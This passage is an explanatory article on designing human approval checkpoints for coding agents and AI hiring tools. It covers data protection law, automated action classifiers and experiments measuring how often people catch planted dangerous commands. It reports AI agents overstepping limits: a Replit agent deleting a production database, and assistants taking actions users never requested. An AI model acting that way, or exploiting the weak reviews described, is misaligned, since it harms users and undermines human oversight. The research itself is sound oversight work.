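# Designing Meaningful Human Oversight Checkpoints for Coding Agents and AI Recruitment Platforms

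## What is a human checkpoint, and where do coding and hiring tools have one?

A human checkpoint is a point where software waits for a person's decision before its work takes effect. Coding agents and AI recruitment platforms can both carry out many steps of a task unaided, and both have checkpoints. A coding agent plans a software task, edits files and runs commands, whereas earlier coding assistants only suggested text for a programmer to accept. An AI recruitment platform helps an employer sort job applications by scoring CVs, ranking candidates and, increasingly, conducting the first interview. A developer who watches an agent and interrupts when something looks wrong also provides oversight, as does a manager who reads a monthly report on rejected candidates, but these are not checkpoints because the software doesn't wait for either person's decision.

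Coding agents are already routine. The programming-tools company JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 for *AI Coding Agents* (2026), and 90% used an agent at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Use was lower in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), where 59% of about 1,100 respondents used agents in late April, up from 31% a year earlier. Its respondents included students and academic researchers, but that explains only part of the gap, since even among its full-stack developers only 40% used agents daily.

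Hiring tools are less widely used. SHRM, the US association of human resources professionals, found in December 2025 that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. It also found that 39% used AI somewhere in human resources, as did 60% of employers with at least 5,000 staff. Vendors report faster growth. Greenhouse, which sells recruitment software, polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries and found that 52% of employers were already introducing AI interviews, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026).

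### The six parts of a checkpoint

A full description of a checkpoint covers what triggers it, what the reviewer sees, who reviews, what choices that person has, what the choice changes, and what the system records. Two products that both advertise "human review" can differ on all of these points.

The trigger for a checkpoint may be a type of action (any command that deletes files), a stage in the work (before a change joins the shared code) or a threshold (a score below a set number). The trigger also determines which cases no person will see. The reviewer may see the raw material, such as the code or the CV, or only a software-generated summary or score. The reviewer may be the person who asked for the work, a colleague, or a specialist from another team.

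Reviewers can often do more than approve or reject. Some tools let them edit the proposal or send it back, and some let them approve all similar requests in future, so that one decision covers many requests. A rejection may stop the action, or it may only add a note to a file while the process continues. The record of the decision may contain only the outcome, or also the reason, the time taken and the material on the reviewer's screen. Data protection law has its own test of whether a person's involvement in a decision is meaningful, and the result depends on how these parts work together.

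### A coding task, from request to deployment

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to split customers' addresses, which are stored in a single column of a database table, into separate columns for street, city and postcode. The table is in production, meaning it is part of the live system that customers use. The agent has to write a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database and moves the existing data into the new structure, and update all the code that reads addresses.

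A person can step in before any of this work starts. Claude Code, which 39% of the developers in the JetBrains survey used at work, has a plan mode in which the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan. It normally cannot edit the source code until the developer approves. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, the developer can approve the plan and let the agent proceed automatically, approve it and then check each edit, or send it back with comments. The developer can also rewrite the plan directly. Reviewing the plan is an easy way to notice, for example, that the agent intends to delete the old address column in the same step that fills the new ones.

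Once work begins, action approval requires a person's yes or no for selected individual actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from reviewing the finished code, because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving a trace in that code.

In March 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval of every file write and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Interactive sessions in current versions start in auto mode, where a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the person. Most edits inside the project folder skip even that review. The classifier blocks certain actions by default, including production deployments and migrations, so it should block an attempt to run the address migration on the live table. The developer can then approve the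 blocked action, or authorise it in the conversation by naming the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking the person for approval. There is still a human checkpoint, but the developer mainly sees the exceptions that the classifier picks out.

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Wang, Li and Tian found that 15 of 21 production agent systems asked people to approve actions as the agent worked. They also wrote that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Auto mode now does, at least for routine actions.

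When the agent finishes, it submits its work as a pull request, a proposed code change. In code review, a person examines the change before it is merged into the shared code. Teams that store their code on GitHub can require approvals before a merge. Under the rules in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the developer who asked Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, for a change cannot give a required approval, so someone else has to review it. This protection depends on the settings of the repository, where the project's shared code is stored. Anthropic notes that Claude Code in auto mode may push changes straight to a project's main branch unless the repository's rules prevent it.

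Administrators can remove people from this stage too. GitHub normally runs automated workflows on Copilot's changes only after a person clicks a button, because those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. This step also delays the test results, and GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that removes it. Since September, administrators can also let Copilot's approval count towards the required number of approvals, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). This option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to chosen files.

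The address migration changes customer data only when it runs, which happens at deployment, when the new version goes live. A team can name required reviewers for deployments on GitHub, and the deployment job waits until one of them approves or rejects it. This approval matters more for the address table than the merge does, because merging leaves the data unchanged.

GitHub keeps a history of code changes and reviews, but few developers keep comparable records of what their coding agents did. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 41 of 203 agent users reported logging or auditing agent actions. The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey panel, so the share among all developers may differ.

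A checkpoint also covers only the actions that trigger it. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live resources during a development task.

### A hiring process, from application to offer

A company might advertise one customer service job and receive 1,000 applications. Fortune (2026) reported an average of about 254 applications per job on Greenhouse's platform, but it also described employers who receive hundreds or thousands within days.

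The application form may begin with knock-out questions, which accept only "yes" or "no". A typical one asks whether the applicant has the right to work in the country. On the platform Workable, an employer can disqualify everyone who answers "no", though those applicants still receive the ordinary confirmation email. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, does not count this filtering as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the person. Human judgement enters earlier, when somebody writes the question. If the question is badly worded, no later checkpoint will catch the applicants it wrongly removes unless a recruiter reviews the disqualified applications.

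The remaining applications receive a fit score, which is a number, colour or rank for how well each candidate suits the job. According to Greenhouse's *Operational readiness guide*, a recruiter lists the qualifications for the job and gives each a weight, and the software compares every CV with the list. It then shows a score, highlighted passages and a breakdown of the matching skills. If the software cannot read a CV, or the applicant has opted out of AI review, it flags the application for a person to read in full.

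Hiring products differ in what they do after scoring applicants. Greenhouse's tool neither rejects nor advances anyone automatically. Kula's *Knockout questions* describes a platform that can automatically reject applicants based on an AI score, separately from its knock-out rules. Workday sells a feature that lets top-rated applicants skip a step and go directly to the hiring manager's review. The same kind of score can therefore lead to a human checkpoint or bypass one.

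Ranking and shortlisting are harder to classify. Suppose the recruiter sorts the 1,000 applications by score, reads the top 60 and invites 30 people to interview. The software has rejected nobody, but 940 applicants are out of the running without anyone having looked at their applications. Spending three minutes on every application would take 50 hours. The ICO's *Key findings* describe this conflict between efficiency and human involvement in each decision, which the regulator saw most clearly where employers were turning people down. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which drew on evidence from more than 30 employers that volunteered to talk, concluded that many of them were probably relying on solely automated decisions, meaning decisions without meaningful human involvement. Some of those employers believed that their tools only supported a human decision.

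Interviews used to be where a person reliably met the candidate, but AI interviews change that. Human Resources Director reported that Greenhouse advises employers who use them to set a "human review checkpoint", where a recruiter reviews the AI-generated scores before anyone advances or is turned down. By Greenhouse's count, only three in 100 applications reach any interview, which would mean 30 people for this job. The ICO found that employers mostly automate the early stages, before any direct human contact, so human attention goes mainly to the few candidates who remain for the final interviews and the offer.

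Greenhouse lets an employer export the match category and the reasoning behind it from the time a candidate advanced or dropped out. An auditor would also want to know whether the recruiter had opened the CV.

The table sets out one plausible checkpoint for each of the two cases.

| Part | Address table: running the migration on live data | 1,000 applicants: rejection after scoring |
|---|---|---|
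| Trigger | The deployment job reaches the production step | The recruiter closes the screening stage |
| What the reviewer sees | The script, test results and number of rows affected | Fit score, highlighted passages and the CV |
| Reviewer | A developer who did not request the change | A recruiter |
| Choices | Approve, reject or send back | Advance, reject or hold |
| What the choice changes | Customers' stored addresses | Whether the applicant can still get the job |
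| Record | Reviewer, time and version of the script | Score, reasoning, outcome and reviewer |

### How the two settings differ

A development team can often check code before relying on it. The shop can run the migration on a copy of the address table and compare the addresses before and after. If a fault appears later, the team can usually return to the previous version of the code, but this does not undo every kind of damage. Once the migration has deleted the old column, restoring the old code does not bring the data back, and the shop needs a backup. Restoring the code also cannot make a leaked password secret again.

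Hiring has no equivalent of running the tests, because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job. The company learns how its one new employee performs, a little about the other 29 people it interviewed, and nothing about the remaining 970. A researcher can plant a known bug in a code change and count how many reviewers catch it, but an employer's ordinary files contain no list of wrong rejections, so employers have only impressions of their mistakes. In the Greenhouse poll, 90% believed that they had turned away real candidates because an application looked fake or AI-generated, but that belief doesn't establish how many people were involved or who they were.

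The reviewer's stake also differs. A developer who approves an agent's work usually benefits if it is good and has to fix it if it is bad, although customers may suffer in the meantime. A recruiter who rejects an applicant because of a poor score saves time, while the applicant loses out. The company also loses if it passes over the best candidate, but it has no way of knowing.

Applicants don't often get the chance to point out the mistake either. Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* reports that, among people who had completed an AI interview, 28% moved to the next round, 13% received a formal rejection and 51% never heard back. Applicants who never hear back have no decision to challenge. An employer could in principle reverse a wrongful rejection until another candidate fills the job, but someone would first have to notice the mistake.

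## What makes a review meaningful rather than nominal?

A review is meaningful if the reviewer could realistically reach a different decision from the software and that decision would take effect. In a nominal review, a person only confirms an outcome that the software has already settled. Data protection law has to distinguish the two because it gives people extra rights when software alone decides something important about them. Without a test of what the person contributes, an employer could avoid its duties by having a recruiter click to approve each decision.

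### European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

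The rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) points out that, taken literally, this would let any human involvement escape the rule. Guidance that European regulators issued in 2018 therefore requires companies to ensure that oversight is meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The ICO later summarised that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, must weigh it up and interpret it, and should not apply it routinely. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), reviewers must also be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the software. If they routinely agree with it and cannot show that they assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

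Human review can also happen after the decision. Where the GDPR allows software to decide alone, the people affected can ask for human intervention. The ICO quotes European guidance that the reviewer needs "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". Green considers this a weak protection because the person has already suffered the harm, may not know about the right, and may wait a long time for an answer. For a job applicant, the vacancy may be filled by then.

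*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. A bank that receives the score decides whether to lend. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the CJEU relied on the referring German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

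The court was worried that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection and create a risk of circumventing Article 22, according to the judgment quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the ruling extends the article to companies that supply scores for others to use.

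The same reasoning could apply to a fit score. If an employer rejects nearly everyone with a low score, the vendor may legally be making the decision, even though a recruiter clicks "reject" each time. However, the court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A high rate of agreement does not by itself show strong reliance, because a recruiter who reads every CV carefully will also agree with an accurate score most of the time. The employer therefore needs evidence that the recruiter examined the cases.

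Earlier in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had applied Article 22 to two ride-hailing companies, Uber and Ola. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases of drivers whose accounts it closed for suspected fraud, but the court found the staff's involvement little more than symbolic. In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola to explain its automated decisions to drivers.

The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's system automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first, according to Xinhua's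 *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine.

European regulators have chosen the use of AI in hiring as the subject of their coordinated enforcement in 2027, according to *Actualité du CEPD*, a notice from the French regulator CNIL.

### The UK's Article 22A

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decision-making. The new rules, set out in *Data protection and privacy*, a part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The ICO regards fit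 scores as profiling, so anyone assessing a recruiter's decision must consider how far the recruiter relied on them.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* makes the definition practical by asking whether a person can really influence the decision before it is applied, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it, or simply applies the software's result without considering whether it was appropriate. Authority here means that the employer permits the reviewer to depart from the result. Discretion means that the reviewer has room to judge the individual case, which a fixed cut-off score would remove. For competence, reviewers should have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, according to Inside Privacy's account of draft guidance that the ICO published in March 2026.

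In the ICO's view, designing a system does not count as meaningful involvement in its decisions, because the designer cannot alter a specific outcome. A recruiter who chooses the weights behind a fit score, for example, may influence thousands of outcomes, but does so before any candidate has applied.

A nominal review has different consequences in the UK than in the EU. UK employers may let software decide alone if they provide safeguards. They must tell candidates about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive information, such as health data. Inside Privacy quotes the ICO describing this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions "to a right of challenge with safeguards". An employer therefore breaks the rules if it mistakes nominal reviews for human decisions and so provides no safeguards,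 which the ICO suspects is common. The government can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

### The EU AI Act and California

The EU AI Act regulates the hiring tool itself, in addition to the decision. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and it divides responsibility for human oversight between the tool's provider and the employer. Article 14 requires the provider to build the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

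- understand what the tool can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a recommendation in place of one's own check of the evidence;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the tool, for example with a stop button.

Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for hiring tools.

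Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe the list in Article 14 as a loose collection of useful items. These range from a stop button, which is very specific, to an understanding of the tool's limits, which could mean almost anything. They also note that the list covers the tool's output but not its input, which in hiring is the application. A recruiter may understand what a score of 40 means without realising that the software misread the candidate's CV.

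California's definition is shorter and easier to apply. Under regulations the state's privacy agency completed in 2025, human involvement means a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. If any of these is missing, the software counts as a substitute for a human decision-maker. The rules cover hiring, and businesses that already use such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

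### Why coding tools mostly fall outside these rules

These laws protect people from decisions that others make about them. A developer who approves the address migration from the previous section is deciding how to change a database table. Customers may suffer if the migration destroys their addresses, and the shop still has a legal duty to keep their data secure, but Article 22 does not cover the approval. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary software development either.

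The two settings can overlap, for instance when a coding agent helps build a hiring tool. The law then applies to the finished tool's decisions about applicants. A careful code review would not make those decisions less automated, because approving the code is part of designing the system.

For most coding work, the standard for a meaningful review comes from the team's own engineering rules about who must approve a change, which tests must pass and what may reach the live system. The team can weaken these rules whenever it likes, but it usually has to repair what a poor review lets through, so it has a reason to care whether reviews catch problems, not just whether approval is recorded.

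### Four conditions of effective oversight

The legal tests overlap but don't quite match, so it helps to ask what a reviewer needs to prevent harm. Sterz and colleagues start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

The person needs *causal power*, meaning the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives no such power, nor does a comment box that nobody reads. They also need *epistemic access*, which means understanding well enough for the task what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what they would achieve.

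*Self-control* means that the person can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, as can a job so dull that a normal person's attention drifts. Finally, the person must have *fitting intentions*, meaning that they want to reduce the risk. An admissions officer with racist views might have the power, knowledge and concentration required, but use them to push down applicants the software had ranked highly.

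On one account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, and their oversight is effective if they also have fitting intentions. It follows that an organisation cannot fairly blame a reviewer it gave no real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports experimental evidence that fits this account. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. The finding concerns how people perceived their role, so it does not establish that a real choice would have made them better at preventing crashes.

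Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of the four conditions. They think a competent person is more likely to understand the situation, stay in control and use their power well, so competence matters through its effect on those conditions. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. Words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" are deliberately vague because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight.

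This vagueness is reasonable in a definition but makes a checkpoint harder to design or audit. Intentions are especially hard to inspect. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair score is to invite people who look weaker on paper. An organisation can remove such conflicts, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work may encourage suitable intentions, but neither guarantees them.

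### Six working conditions

The legal tests and the four conditions can be combined into six conditions that apply to both coding and hiring and that an outsider could check.

The reviewer must see evidence that could show the recommendation is wrong. Someone reviewing a job application needs the CV or the candidate's answers as well as the score, and someone reviewing the address migration needs the script as well as the agent's summary of it. Under both European guidance and the Californian definition, reviewers should consider relevant information besides the software's output.

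The reviewer must be able to understand and judge the evidence. A recruiter who has never worked in a laboratory may not recognise that two names refer to the same technique. A developer who doesn't know databases may read every line of a migration without seeing that it will delete data. Training in how the AI tool works is useful but cannot replace knowledge of the job or the code.

Reviewers need enough time to read the evidence, because evidence they don't read can't affect their decision. Sterz and colleagues point out that time pressure can undermine a reviewer's knowledge and, in extreme cases, their power to intervene. The legal definitions do not specify how long a review should take, and the right amount of time depends on the case.

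Reviewers must be free to reject an output without being penalized for it. Even with formal authority, they can still face strong pressure to agree. If they have to file a report to override the software but not to accept its output, agreeing is easier. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who expect to have trouble justifying an override may leave a wrong output in place.

The software must wait for the reviewer's decision before it acts. Reviewing a deployment after the migration has run may help the team recover, but it cannot prevent any loss the migration caused. In hiring, a later review can still matter if the employer can reinstate the candidate, but it only remedies a decision already made.

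A person must review every case that the organisation says a person reviews, such as every rejected job application. This requirement does not follow from the four conditions in Sterz and colleagues, which describe one person's position in one situation. A recruiter may review 60 of 1,000 applications effectively and never see the other 940. The ICO's approach requires meaningful human involvement in each decision about each candidate, so a good review of those 60 does not count towards the rest.

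Coverage does not require a person to look at everything. Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could select the cases that most need a reviewer's attention, and Claude Code's auto mode does something similar with an agent's actions. Such a checkpoint can meet the coverage condition if the organisation describes it accurately, as a review of selected cases. In hiring, however, the law still treats decisions that no person reviews as solely automated.

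### A nominal and a meaningful review

The ICO gives two contrasting examples from hiring. In the first, a manager sees each candidate's answers and overall score, which is marked red, amber or green. The manager was told in training to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on green candidates, looks at some amber ones, and only glances at red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red candidates' rejections as solely automated. In the second, software ranks candidates on their interview answers. A recruiter goes through every score and profile, including the answers, has access to other material such as CVs, and then decides whether each person progresses. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement.

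| Condition | Manager with red, amber and green scores | Recruiter who reads every profile |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence beyond the recommendation | Available, but barely used for red candidates | Answers, with access to CVs |
| Competence to judge it | Some training in the process | Not specified |
| Enough time | A glance for each red candidate | Not specified |
| Authority without penalty | Can select candidates; penalties not specified | Makes the final decision; penalties not specified |
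| A decision before the effect | Yes | Yes |
| Coverage of every case | No | Yes |

The manager's process fails because of how the manager divides their attention, which a written policy would not reveal. The process would look sound in that policy because the answers are on the screen, the manager has had training, and nobody is rejected until the manager clicks. The same manager may also review the green candidates properly, so one hiring round can contain both meaningful and nominal reviews.

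The recruiter's process is clearly better, but the example omits things an employer would need to know. Reading every profile is realistic for 40 candidates, but with 1,000 candidates and one afternoon, the recruiter would soon be glancing too. The example also doesn't show that the recruiter can recognise a wrong score. The recruiter's review could change the outcome, as the law requires, but the example doesn't show how often it would do so correctly.

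Suppose the deployment job for the address migration is waiting for approval, and a developer sees that all the tests passed and approves it without opening the script. The software waited and the developer had the authority to refuse, but the review was nominal. A colleague who reads the script might notice that it deletes the old address column too early, check whether there is a recent backup, and send the change back. For that review to be meaningful, the colleague also needs to know that delaying the release won't count against them.

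### Green's objection

A checkpoint could meet all six conditions and still catch few mistakes. Ben Green raises a similar objection to oversight rules in general. Green examined 41 policy documents on governments' use of algorithms, of which 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 relied on human discretion and seven required meaningful human input. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggested that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider other information.

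Green argues that the evidence does not support these hopes. People often override algorithms in the wrong cases. Judges in several US jurisdictions, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output. Organisations also adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to detect its bad predictions.

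Green's second claim is that oversight rules can make matters worse by legitimising flawed tools. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing. The tool predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It also upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the COMPAS score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because there is no reason to use the score if it may not change any sentence, and the concerns about errors and bias remain if it does.

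Oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed the investigators, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who chose the system more responsible than the officers who used it. An employer could similarly buy an unreliable tool for scoring candidates' fit on the assurance that recruiters make the final decision, then blame a recruiter who had seconds to look at each candidate.

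How widely the objection applies depends on whether people are generally unable to oversee algorithms or have mostly had to do it under bad conditions. Sterz and colleagues consider the research mixed and cite cases in which operators caught errors, including one from a study of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Green cites the same study, in which staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes, but gives more weight to contrary evidence. Green also accepts that better design could help, such as having people make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion.

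Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, which nobody can verify at the time. This makes the objection stronger for hiring than for coding, where a developer who doubts a change can test it first and doesn't have to predict outcomes better than the software. Code review may still fail for other reasons.

### Showing that the oversight works

Green would move the burden of proof to the organisation that wants to use the algorithm, and have regulators assume that human oversight does not work until there is evidence that it does. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable for the decision at all. If people are to oversee it, the agency would also need evidence that they can do so and that their oversight improves decisions. Green proposes gathering this evidence through laboratory experiments, first with members of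 the public, because these are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. The agency would publish its case and wait for democratic approval. After adoption, it would keep monitoring how staff respond to the algorithm.

A software team could meet this standard fairly easily. Before relying on approvals for an agent's database changes, it could give reviewers a set of real changes with known mistakes planted among them (seeded errors) and count how many of the mistakes they stop. The result would also help the team decide which approvals to keep. Green thinks a trustworthy algorithm can handle decisions that need little discretion with little or no human involvement, and that too much involvement may even make the results worse. An agent's routine edits may belong in this category, but deleting customer data probably doesn't.

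Human review is harder to test in hiring, but an employer can create applications with an indisputable software error, such as a low score for someone whose CV clearly lists every required qualification, and see whether recruiters correct it. This measures how well recruiters catch obvious errors, but not whether they improve the choice between two plausible candidates.

The remedy has other limits. Recruiters who know they are in an experiment may read more carefully than they would when busy with normal work, which is one reason the later monitoring matters. Public approval is a procedure for government agencies, and a private employer has no city council to review its plans. A good catch rate also cannot justify a tool that should not be in use. If a fit score rewards something irrelevant to the job, recruiters who reliably correct its calculation errors will still rank candidates on the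 wrong basis.

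## How often do people catch a coding agent's mistakes?

In experiments, people supervising AI agents have caught from about 14% to about 60% of the problems that researchers planted, depending heavily on the kind of problem and how often it appeared. In ordinary work nobody knows how many mistakes got through, so company records usually give only the override rate, which is the share of all proposals, right or wrong, that people reject or change.

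Action approval and code review need separate evidence because a person approving an action has a few seconds to judge a command that has not run yet, while a reviewer can read the finished code, run it and try to break it.

### Dangerous commands in permission prompts

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest experiment on action approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

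The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Both caught 137 commands, and both missed 110. The check blocked 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the check let through, so adding their decisions to it would have raised the catch rate by only about half a percentage point.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's block rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Some of the drop could be because testers who click quickly get through more prompts and so may make up more of the late group, although people are also known to pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly.

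Chance does not explain the low overall rate, since the margin of error with this many testers is about two percentage points. But the rate may be different for developers working on their own projects. Developers might catch more, because the testers had no data of their own to lose, had less reason to know which files or services mattered, and may not have thought a deletion in a test environment was worth preventing. Developers might also catch less, because people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes can look reasonable. The experiment cannot show which of these differences matters more, so it does not establish that a developer would miss 86% of the threats to their own production database. It does show that putting an obviously dangerous command in front of a person, with a button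 to refuse it, is not enough to make most people refuse.

The comparison with the automated check is also incomplete, because Anthropic doesn't report how often the check wrongly blocked safe commands. A check that blocked every command would have caught every unsafe one. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, but this figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks. Anthropic was also testing its own product. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

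People did much better in a different task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. The rate varied widely by action. Of the 34 participants, 27 refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, but only four stopped it from calling the airport to confirm a flight.

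Overreach was common in this experiment, so participants saw something to refuse every few prompts, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The prompts also described each action in plain language, including any sum of money or recipient, and most people can judge a $25 lounge pass more easily than a shell command. Some participants may have wanted the assistant to call the airport. The two catch rates are therefore better evidence of how the tasks differed than of whether developers are worse supervisors than other people.

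### What users approve in everyday work

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of action prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, but the approval rate alone doesn't show that, because if one prompt in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, so they are clearly not accepting whatever it proposes. A rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught a mistake, because they may prefer another design or have thought of a new requirement. Users seem to consider plans more carefully than actions before approving them, though plans also contain more to disagree with.

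Many users have reduced the number of permission prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing certain shell commands to run without asking. Some of these rules allow any command, and others allow any Python program, which is almost as permissive in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. In those sessions, action approval catches effectively no mistakes because nobody is reviewing the actions.

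Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. An AI model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk in an ordinary session. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

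*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests, allowing more than one answer. 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so either they were less careful than the survey respondents or people overestimate how closely they look.

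Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 agent users and compared how these developers treat an agent's code and its actions. Of those surveyed, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share who often did so for a given type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools.

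Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. A team therefore cannot assume that its most thorough code reviewers are also checking what the agent does on their machines.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard about and how many requests they approved. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where failures can injure people or stop operations, also reported more unreviewed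 approvals than the rest for six of the seven action types.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show code changes line by line, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without looking closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The survey cannot show that reading diffs caused the extra care, and all of its figures depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can also be sensible, so the 64% is not an error rate.

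### Hidden defects in finished code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested how well people check an agent's finished code. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to build six small functions with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. The researchers controlled the agent's output so that each round had one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one with a visible defect.

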